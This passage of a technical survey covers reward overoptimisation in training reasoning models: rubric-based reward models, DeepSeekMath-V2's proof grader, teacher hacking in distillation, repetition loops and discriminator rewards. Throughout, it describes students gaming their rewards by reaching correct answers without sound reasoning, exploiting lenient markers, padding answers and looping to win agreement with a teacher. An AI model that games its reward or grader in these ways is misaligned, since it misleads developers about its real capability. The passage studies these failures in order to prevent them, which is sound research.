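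Larger models have the problem too. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions selected for difficulty. On each question, the baseline had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Human annotators found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because the annotators had trouble following that model's terse arguments. Many of the faults they describe are lapses of rigour, such as asserting that a pattern repeats without proving it, or ignoring the case where a denominator is zero.

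### Correct answers without any reasoning

In a miracle step, one of the six types, the right expression appears and nothing in the solution explains where it came from. To find out whether the baseline could reach answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it write only a final answer. They listed its 64 best candidates for each problem using beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers in parallel. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time.

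Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of these answers before RL began, so it can jump to a remembered answer when a derivation fails. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and one of their examples is better explained by the model estimating an answer than remembering one. The question asks how many starting positions up to 2024 in a token game are wins for the second player, and the answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates include 1012, 1518, 506 and 675, which are a half, three quarters, a quarter and about a third of 2024, as we would expect if it was estimating a plausible fraction.

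In either case, the model can reach the answer without deriving it, and an outcome reward reinforces this shortcut even if, as Wen and colleagues found, sound reasoning becomes more common on average.

### Marking the working

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each training problem so that the reward would depend on the working. Their prompt includes an example rubric for proving that four points form a square. It awards 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and 3 for linking those properties to the conclusion. A solution that proves only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because the shape could still be a rhombus. Each rubric must accept any valid method, and the prompt requires criteria that a marker can observe, not vague ones such as "rigor". The team dropped problems on which Gemini's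 answer disagreed with the reference answer.

Gemini then used the rubrics to mark solutions from the baseline and from itself. When people checked 1,320 of these marks, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. Marking every solution with Gemini during RL would have been expensive, so the team trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to do it. This scorer, the *Rubric Reward Model*, reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a mark from 0 to 10. It learned first by SFT on Gemini's marks and then by RL with the reward

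R = 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark| / 10

This is an indirect form of distillation, in which the student learns from the larger model's marking and never sees its solutions.

Suppose the scorer marks the four pencil solutions out of 10. The sound one gets 10, and the one that subtracts dollars from pencils gets 2. The solution that ended at $8 gets 6 because it correctly worked out what Maya spent but forgot to subtract it from $10. The last gets 1. Divided by 10, these marks have a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.356, so the GRPO advantages are +1.47, −0.77, +0.35 and −1.05. Training now makes the lucky answer less probable and the mostly sound solution with a wrong answer more probable.

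Mang and colleagues compared three ways of detecting false positives, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most of the unsound solutions and rarely flags sound ones. The rubric scorer reached 0.693, compared with 0.549 for Qwen3-4B given definitions of the six types but no rubric, and 0.381 for an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM. These results do not establish that rubrics caused the improvement, because only the rubric scorer had trained on Gemini's marks. Having Gemini score solutions without a rubric would settle the question, but the team could not afford it. They estimate that this would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, whereas writing a rubric takes one. *FAPO* (2025) takes a more direct approach and trains a detector for "flawed positives".

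The marks track soundness. Of the solutions marked 0, 98.2% were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those marked 10. RL trains the student to get full marks, but about one in six solutions with full marks was still flawed.

### What the student learned

Mang and colleagues trained a second student from the same base model on the same problems for the same 200 steps, but rewarded it for its rubric score instead of its final answer. They evaluated both students with *Verified Pass@N*, which is Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K with Gemini judging the reasoning. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% for the baseline to 62.6% for the rubric-trained student. Ordinary pass@1024, which counts correct answers regardless of the reasoning, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%.

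These figures show what a student can do at least once in 1,024 attempts at each of 30 questions. This test is generous and sensitive to the judge's mistakes. In a comparison with human annotators, Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound (about 3%). If a student produced 50 unsound solutions with the correct answer to one question, and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would accept at least one of them 78% of the time. But nearly all of the errors in the comparison were on the baseline's solutions, so they probably made the rubric's advantage look smaller.

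Gemini was much more likely to err by being too strict than too lenient. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound. The rate was almost the same for both students, at 17% for the rubric-trained one and 16% for the baseline, so the comparison between them is fair, but Gemini's strictness inflates the number of false positives.

The same human labels suggest a more modest improvement than the headline result. The annotators found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers from the baseline (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained student (33%). The rubric-trained student produced more solutions with sound reasoning, but the share of its correct answers with flaws was only slightly smaller. The team collected these labels to test the judge, so they give only rough estimates of both rates, but they provide the only comparison of the two students that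 does not depend on Gemini.

The kinds of flaw changed more. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while errors that do not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. All these counts exclude solutions that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. The counts therefore measure how well the reward removed flaws that the rubric could detect.

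The change shows in one problem where both models' solutions count as false positives, but only the rubric-trained student's main argument is sound. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The baseline treated each reflection or move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was correct only because two rounds return any point to its starting place. The rubric-trained student derived that fact and used it properly, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end.

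Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. They report a correlation of −0.24 between length and verified correctness as evidence that the student was not padding its work to raise its score. This evidence is weak because hard problems tend to produce solutions that are both longer and more often wrong, so the correlation could be negative even if the scorer gave longer solutions higher marks. A better test would be to pad solutions and check whether their marks rise.

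A more serious limitation is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the scorer's training data and judged the results. Any kind of argument that it rates too highly would therefore raise both the reward and the measured quality. The scorer also stayed fixed while the student changed, which makes it a proxy of the kind Gao and colleagues studied.

### How rubric rewards fail

Work on longer training runs suggests that 200 steps may have been too few for overoptimisation to appear. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark a separate test set. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's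 score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Step counts do not transfer between experiments, but if the medical run had stopped at step 200, both scores would still have been rising.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why mistakes among the best-scoring answers do the most damage. The ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers by proxy score has 63% of the probability after training, at a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats. If the proxy ranks those answers wrongly, ranking the rest well hardly helps. By this argument, the unsound solutions that make up 17.6% of those with full marks affect Mang and colleagues' student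 model more than any confusion between scores of 2 and 3.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on health and finance questions, student models trained with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the question alone improved early and then declined quickly. The decline came much later when GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics over several rounds by comparing pairs of excellent answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, the same weakness as in the mathematics study, though scores on professional benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

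Better marking addresses only part of the problem, because the rubric itself can be faulty. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated such faults from errors in applying the rubric. They trained 7-billion-parameter students on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong marker, and compared the marks with those of three frontier models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak marker that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the marker inferred something the answer had never stated or supported. In mathematics, a marker that made the same error would fill in the missing derivation behind a miracle step.

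Even with the strong marker, the trained student did better by the rubric but worse overall. The three frontier models preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the student had gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised it for being wrong or bloated. Mang and colleagues' model rubric is better protected, since it requires calculations without errors and an argument without gaps. But their student also wrote longer solutions and made more harmless errors, which looks like a mild version of the same effect.

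In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, to an otherwise normal rubric score. Students learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They found it sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. In mathematics, solutions that check their work are often better, so a marker that overvalues visible checking would be easy to exploit.

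Xie and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics. After training with one rubric score for the whole solution, an 8-billion-parameter model used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per answer on AIME 2025, up from 0.9. It looped, repeatedly rewriting and rechecking its work, in 48.1% of its answers, and those answers were correct less than half as often as the others. The untrained model had looped in 56.8% of answers, mostly without the self-correction, so the reward alone did not cause the looping. When they tied each rubric item to a particular step and kept the rubric score separate from the reward for a correct answer, looping fell to 26.5% and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 72.5%.

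Most proposed remedies try to avoid giving the student a fixed target to optimise. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, which reduced the later decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter student fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped and 21.5 points when none were. *CARE* (2026) updates the rubrics during training as new exploits appear, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's flaws a student will exploit, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

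### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grading of proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check, and abandoned PRMs partly because it feared reward hacking. Ten months later it trained a model to write proofs, using a learned grader's scores as the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used one short rubric for every problem. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0.

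Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs on this scale. The grader then learned by RL to list the flaws in a proof and give it a mark, with a reward of 1 minus the distance from the expert's mark. Like an answer check, this reward allowed false positives, because a grader that gave a bad proof the right mark but invented the flaws would earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts assess the grader's reports and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the mark. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. The meta-verifier supplied these quality scores as well as part of the reward, so some of the rise may reflect overoptimisation against the meta-verifier.

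The proof-writing model had to assess its own work too. For a response in the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (grader's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (agreement of the self-assigned mark with the grader's) × (meta-verifier's score for the self-review)

A model that wrote a worthless proof and claimed it was perfect would get 0. If it admitted the failure and correctly identified the flaws, it would get 0.24. A proof worth half marks with an honest review would get 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. This rewards the model for finding and fixing errors before finishing, and for reporting any that remain.

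Shao and colleagues retrained this grader as the proofs improved, whereas Mang and colleagues' scorer stayed fixed. Errors were harder to find in the better proofs, so Shao's team ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts, then trained the next grader on the labelled proofs. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

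Human experts marked the final competition proofs, so the results are better evidence than scores from the system's own grader. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model without the meta-verifier or with a fixed grader, so the results show that the whole system works but not how much each safeguard contributed.

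Other developers have adopted parts of the design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reuses the three-level rubric and the meta-verification prompt to generate traces for supervised fine-tuning, so its student learns by imitation to check a marker's report. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) applies the idea outside mathematics. It trains a reward model and uses a second model to lower that model's reward when the reward model picks the right answer for bad reasons. In tests over 200 training steps, this improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

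Automatic marking of proofs can still be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used another DeepSeek model to mark DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the advanced half of an olympiad benchmark. Averaging 64 markings per proof gave a score of 73.8%, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7%, 4.2 points below the human rating.

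## Students that overoptimise agreement with the teacher

Answer checks and rubrics both need someone to decide in advance what counts as a good solution. Distillation can avoid this by rewarding the student for agreeing with the teacher, on the assumption that a student that matches a good model will also be good. But the teacher makes mistakes, so agreement is also a proxy, and a student can become less accurate as it agrees with the teacher more.

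### Teacher hacking

Detecting this requires some measure of the truth, which developers usually lack. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, used a larger model in place of the truth, much as Gao and colleagues did. Their *oracle* was Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher and a student on a limited set of the oracle's answers, then trained the student, without the oracle, to match the teacher's token probabilities. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models, with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters.

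Tiapkin and colleagues define *teacher hacking* as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the truth. They used the divergence between student and teacher as the proxy, and the divergence between student and oracle as the gold measure.

Checking a student's agreement with its teacher on held-out prompts would catch overfitting but not teacher hacking. An overfitted student matches the teacher on the training prompts but gets worse at matching it on new ones, whereas a student that hacks its teacher keeps matching it on both. For example, if a teacher tends to leave dates out of its summaries, a student that learns to do the same will agree with the teacher more closely on every new article, but its summaries will be worse.

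In the main experiment, the 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 prompts from XSum, a set of news articles. The 250-million-parameter student trained on these fixed summaries for 50 epochs. On held-out prompts, the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, while its divergence from the oracle fell and then rose, so plotting one against the other gives a U-shaped curve. The divergence from the oracle also worsened on WMT-14, an English–German translation set, and Natural Instructions, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The effect on XSum was small, with the whole U spanning about one nat at a divergence of around 19. With the largest teacher and the smallest student, the divergence from the teacher also rose slightly, which is ordinary overfitting.

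A developer without an oracle can still look for a warning sign of teacher hacking in how the student's divergence from the teacher changes during training. When the student trained on fresh answers, the divergence after k epochs roughly followed a power law, c·k^(−a), where c and a are constants. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With a fixed dataset, the curve departed from this line when teacher hacking occurred. A bend is worth investigating, but it could also have other causes, including overfitting.

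Generating new answers in every epoch prevented teacher hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Even when only 10% of batches contained new answers from the student, the gold measure levelled off instead of getting worse. With a fixed dataset, collecting several answers to each prompt helped, as did having a variety of prompts. Using a fifth as many prompts with five answers each left the divergence from the teacher almost unchanged but made the gold measure worse, except in translation, where it made little difference.

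Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that diverse data is the key to preventing overoptimisation. A plausible reason is that a student that has seen the same text dozens of times can reduce its loss further mainly by fitting finer details of the teacher's probabilities, including the teacher's errors. New text gives the student more general patterns to learn.

Training for one to three epochs was safe even on a fixed dataset. DeepSeek trained R1's students for two or three epochs, but this offers only limited reassurance because none of Tiapkin and colleagues' tasks involved long reasoning. They capped answers at between 80 and 256 tokens, while R1's training samples averaged 5,355 tokens.

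### Repetition as an exploit

The results so far suggest that a student should learn from its own fresh text, as it does in on-policy distillation. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that this can fail badly in competition mathematics. The student minimises the usual reverse KL, which gives each token it writes the score

aₜ = log p(oₜ | sₜ) − log q(oₜ | sₜ)

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, oₜ is the token at position t, and sₜ is the question plus everything the student has written so far. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable.

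The weakness is that the teacher's probabilities depend on sₜ, which includes the student's own text, so the student can reduce the divergence by writing text on which the two models happen to agree. Repetitive text is effective because language models tend to continue an established pattern.

Suppose a student has solved Maya's pencil problem and has written "So the change is $2" twenty times, and that the sentence is a single token. The student gives another copy a probability of 0.90 and stopping a probability of 0.10, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Another copy scores log(0.99/0.90) = +0.10, and stopping scores log(0.01/0.10) = −2.3. Training therefore makes the student less likely to stop, although it has already solved the problem. Once its probabilities match the teacher's, both scores are zero and the student receives no penalty for looping.

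A loop also makes the average divergence look better. In one loop that Yu and colleagues examined, the median divergence was 0.0004 nats per token. If a 200-token solution with an average divergence of 0.2 nats per token is followed by 7,000 tokens of such a loop, the average falls to about 0.006.

Yu and colleagues call this *student-induced teacher hacking*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. On a fixed set of problems, the share of outputs with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. When asked about the domain of log x², the trained student wrote a fluent paragraph of argument and repeated it 399 times, until it reached the limit of 31,744 tokens. On a physics question, it found the right answer early, then invented and answered 149 more questions in the same format. Its last boxed answer was not the answer to the original question, so the grader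 marked it wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested how the teacher responds to a loop in two ways. They first took repeated passages from real outputs and varied how many copies came before a fixed continuation. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more confident. In the second test, they cut off looping outputs 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. This rate may be somewhat high because the teacher always chose its most probable token, which makes a loop harder to leave than ordinary sampling does. But training uses the teacher's probabilities, and those clearly favour continuing the loop.

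Reverse KL is still "unhackable" here in the narrow sense that Thinking Machines meant, because the teacher assigns high probability to each repetition, given the ones before it.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, saw the same failure in three other student–teacher pairs. Accuracy improved at first. Then, within about 30 training steps, almost every training output ran to the length limit, and between 30% and 60% ended in heavy repetition. Accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. Repetitive tokens had higher scores than other tokens throughout training, but at first they were too rare to matter. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average score was four to nine times that of the rest. The student trains on its own outputs, so more repetition in them makes its updates favour repetition more strongly. This may explain why the collapse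 was so sudden.

### Two ways of ending an answer

Some of this looping may have a simpler cause. A language model ends its answer with a special end marker, and base models often use a different marker from models trained for conversation. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 1.7-billion-parameter base student with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The teacher favoured a marker to which the student gave a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹. When the student ended an output with its own marker, the teacher gave that token a low score, and the student's probability of using it there fell from about 0.8 to near zero. The student could not easily learn to use the teacher's marker instead, because it almost never sampled it.

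Setting the software to accept either end marker made no difference. Counting the two markers as one action when computing the scores kept answers much closer to the teacher's length, but it did not fully solve the problem. With a student from another model family, K2-Horizon, answers grew longer again late in training, after the student had learned the teacher's marker. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) also found that removing the training signal at the final end marker was not enough to prevent long outputs.

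Yu and colleagues used the same student and a closely related teacher, so mismatched markers probably explain part of the rise in looping to 48.4%. Luo and colleagues also used base models as students. Mismatched markers do not explain why the teacher continues existing loops, an effect Yu and colleagues measured separately.

On-policy distillation sometimes succeeds. Yu and colleagues also trained the smallest student distilled from R1 with a teacher of the same size whose preferred tokens overlapped much more with the student's. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 45.7%, and outputs became shorter.

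### Learning where the models disagree

Yu and colleagues propose a correction called TIDE, which ignores tokens on which the models agree and concentrates on two kinds of disagreement.

Sometimes the student writes a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. The usual score has no lower limit, and the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient. TIDE replaces the score a with

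h(a) = 2(e^(a/2) − 1)

For small disagreements, this score is almost the same as *a*, but it never falls below −2. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is −0.21 instead of −0.22. If the teacher instead gives it a probability of one in a million, the score is −2.0 instead of −13.1.

In other places, the teacher gives a high probability to a token that the student almost never writes, such as one that would lead out of a loop. The student cannot learn to write this token from its own samples. Yu and colleagues looked at positions outside loops where the teacher's most probable token was not among the student's 16 most probable. The student's median probability for that token was about 0.0002, so four samples would include it less than 0.1% of the time. TIDE instead trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. It applies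 each correction only to the worst fifth of positions.

The table gives averages over the nine benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter base student. AOPD is an earlier method that also trains on the teacher's most probable tokens at some positions.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | No boxed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 6.9 | 22,395 | 65.5 |
| GRPO with an answer check, no teacher | 16.3 | 5,261 | 17.1 |
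| AOPD | 18.3 | 5,894 | 4.7 |
| TIDE | 20.3 | 7,294 | 5.4 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation left the student at the 6.9% it scored before training, while training with an answer check and no teacher did much better. TIDE clearly repairs most of the damage, though it leads AOPD by only two points. With the closely matched teacher and student, TIDE beat ordinary on-policy distillation by one point. Training on the teacher's most probable tokens may also teach the student the teacher's end marker, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from breaking loops in other ways.

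Overoptimisation can occur without a drop in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues gave the correction for missing tokens a quarter of its usual weight, accuracy stayed at 20.1%, but the average output grew to 26,900 tokens. The number of outputs without a readable final answer rose from 706 to 5,510.

Other remedies try to keep the student out of loops or limit how much it learns from them. Luo and colleagues mixed in complete reference solutions and penalised divergence from a reference model, which raised average accuracy by 7.2%. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ends an output early when the student and teacher have agreed too closely for too long, which improved performance and shortened the outputs. However, a reference-model penalty that had worked elsewhere made no visible difference in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*,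 which used a different version of the distillation loss.

### When sampling from the student is safe

Tiapkin and colleagues found that sampling from the student prevented teacher hacking, while Yu and colleagues found that it made teacher hacking possible. The two results are compatible because the failures have different causes. A student that trains too long on a fixed dataset learns the teacher's errors on those texts, which new text can remedy. Looping exploits the teacher's poor evaluation of degenerate text, and a student that writes its own training data can produce as much of that text as the length limit allows.

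The length limit was one safeguard in the T5 experiments, because a 128-token summary has room for only a few copies of a sentence. Yu and colleagues allowed 7,168 tokens in training. The T5 students and teachers had also trained on the same oracle's answers before distillation, so the student's text probably resembled the teacher's training data. This fits the better results Yu and colleagues got with a closely matched student and teacher. It also fits the results of Thinking Machines, which first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base student on 400,000 reasoning examples. On-policy distillation then raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps.

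The T5 experiments might also have missed some loops. In the reverse KL runs, Tiapkin and colleagues used the oracle to score the student's own text token by token. If the oracle also assigned high probability to a loop continuing, most of the loop would have counted as agreement with the truth.

Sampling from the student still seems worthwhile for long reasoning if the student starts reasonably close to the teacher. Developers who do this should track repetition and unfinished answers as well as divergence from the teacher.

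### Teachers that favour wrong answers

Agreement with the teacher can mislead even when the student's text contains no loops. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write 16 answers to each question. They compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question and counted how often the incorrect one had the lower reverse KL, meaning that the teacher's probability for it was higher relative to the student's. If reverse KL contained no information about correctness, we would expect this about half the time.

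| Student and teacher | Mathematics, two tests (%) | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (%) | superGPQA, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B and 12B | 22.8, 27.0 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B and 27B | 21.7, 26.4 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 36.3, 39.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 14B | 35.5, 38.6 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 32B | 34.7, 37.9 | 50.4 | 65.6 |

The scores were informative in mathematics but far from reliable. On superGPQA, all three Qwen3 teachers favoured wrong answers more often than right ones. A larger teacher hardly helped in mathematics, and the largest teacher did worst on superGPQA.

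These percentages do not directly measure errors of judgement. Zhan and colleagues added up the divergence over the whole answer, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one because it had fewer tokens on which to disagree. They also judged answers only by their endings, which are an imperfect guide to the reasoning. Even so, on-policy distillation adds up the same log-ratios, so a student that follows them will sometimes learn to prefer wrong answers.

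Zhan and colleagues also show that a teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. They fine-tuned some teachers to move away from the probabilities of a student-like model while still solving their tasks. These teachers still performed well, but the performance of the students they trained collapsed. The concise teacher in the experiments on distilled reinforcement learning was a milder case, since it kept its accuracy but produced a weaker student.

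### A learned judge of resemblance

Token scores require access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies with proprietary models often withhold. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use only the teacher's text. They train a *discriminator*, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score D, to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's. Its loss for each pair is

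−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's is two points higher. The student then learns by GRPO, with D as its reward. Ye and colleagues call the method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, because the student tries to write answers that the discriminator cannot tell from the teacher's.

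Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator's score for an answer y to a prompt x is

D(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO removes it. The remaining term is the score used in on-policy distillation, applied to the whole answer and estimated from text alone.

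The formula also shows why freezing the discriminator encourages overoptimisation. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher writes one kind of answer, A, 80% of the time and another kind, B, the rest of the time. The student writes A only 20% of the time, so the reward for A is log 16 ≈ 2.8 higher than for B. Suppose training then raises the student's rate to 80%. An ideal updated discriminator would score A and B equally, so the reward would no longer push the student to change. A frozen discriminator would still score A 2.8 higher, pushing the student towards writing A every time. If A is the more detailed kind of answer, the student would end up writing detailed answers more often than its teacher does.

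Ye and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator against one updated alongside the student, a comparison that is missing for DeepSeekMath-V2's grader. They used chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. With the frozen discriminator, the student began hacking the reward after about 300 steps, and its answers reached as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token limit. With the updated discriminator, they report thousands of stable steps with "no sign of reward hacking".

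Ye and colleagues' own length measurements support a weaker conclusion, that updating the discriminator prevented runaway length but not a moderate increase on the main test set. On that set, the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens, while those of the five GAD students averaged between 372 and 439. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens before distillation to 439 afterwards. On Vicuna, another test set, the students' answers were also longer than the teacher's, but most of that difference existed before training. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so their results could leave out worse cases.

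Longer answers may have helped the students' scores, since the instructions to the GPT-4o judge listed level of detail among the criteria. But human raters also preferred the GAD students, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% in almost every comparison with the original models or with students trained by SFT. The SFT student matched the teacher's wording more closely than the GAD student did, with more short word sequences in common, but GPT-4o rated the SFT student's answers lower.

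Updating the discriminator creates another difficulty, because one trained only on the student's latest answers can stop detecting earlier faults. For example, if a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator gets few inventions to train on and may stop penalising them, so the student can go back to inventing. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of recent training steps. In one run, the number of checks at which the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one. The students scored one to two points higher on average than with ordinary GAD, and all three judges favoured the change on every test set.

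Both discriminator studies used chat prompts and answers of at most 1,536 tokens. Long mathematical solutions would be a harder test, because a discriminator can learn to recognise the teacher's style without checking the steps. A false positive written in that style could earn a high reward.

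## RLKD: a reward for matching the teacher's sequence of sub-problems

Like GAD, RLKD rewards a student for resembling its teacher, but it compares the order in which the two models solve the parts of a problem. Xu, Pang and colleagues introduced it in *Distilling the Implicit Multi-Branch Structure in LLMs' Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and published it at AAAI as *RLKD* (2026). The student writes its own solutions, and a reward model splits each one into sub-problems. The student earns points until its sub-problems diverge from the teacher's.

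### The case against copying one path

A solver could start the pencil problem by asking how many sets of three pencils Maya buys or what one pencil costs. Each choice leads to others, so a finished trace is one path through a tree of possible paths. Xu and colleagues call choosing the next sub-problem *meta-reasoning* and distinguish it from *solving* that sub-problem. They argue that SFT flattens the tree into a string of tokens, so the student memorises the path the teacher happened to write and gives the tokens that choose a sub-problem no more weight than any others.

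SFT does weight all tokens equally, but the claim about flattening needs qualifying, because the SFT loss does not favour a single path. If a teacher starts with the sets on 60% of problems like this one and with the price of a pencil on 40%, the loss over many traces is lowest for a student that does the same. A student that sees only one trace per question may fall well short of matching those proportions.

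RLKD's reward is more likely to narrow the student's choices. Suppose it compares the student with one random teacher trace. A student that always starts with the sets will match the teacher's first step 60% of the time, while one that copies the teacher's 60–40 mix will match it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The structure reward therefore favours always taking the teacher's most common path, though the KL penalty or the answer check may prevent this.

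### Plans, questions and answers

To compare two solutions, RLKD first converts each into a list of triples containing a plan, a sub-question and an answer. The plan explains why this step comes next without stating its result. For the first step of the pencil problem, the plan might be to count the sets because the price is per set, the sub-question might be "How many sets of three are there in twelve?", and the answer would be "four".

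Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o convert R1's traces from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of questions on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. DeepSeek-V3 checked each conversion against the instructions and sent faulty ones back with comments. The team discarded conversions that still failed after three rewrites, which left 93,625 examples.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples for three epochs. The first epoch used only the loss on the plans, and the second used only the loss on the questions and answers. The third combined the two, with weights that they updated every 100 steps according to the size of each loss. During RL, the resulting model converts the student's solutions into plans, questions and answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges whether these match the corresponding ones from the teacher.

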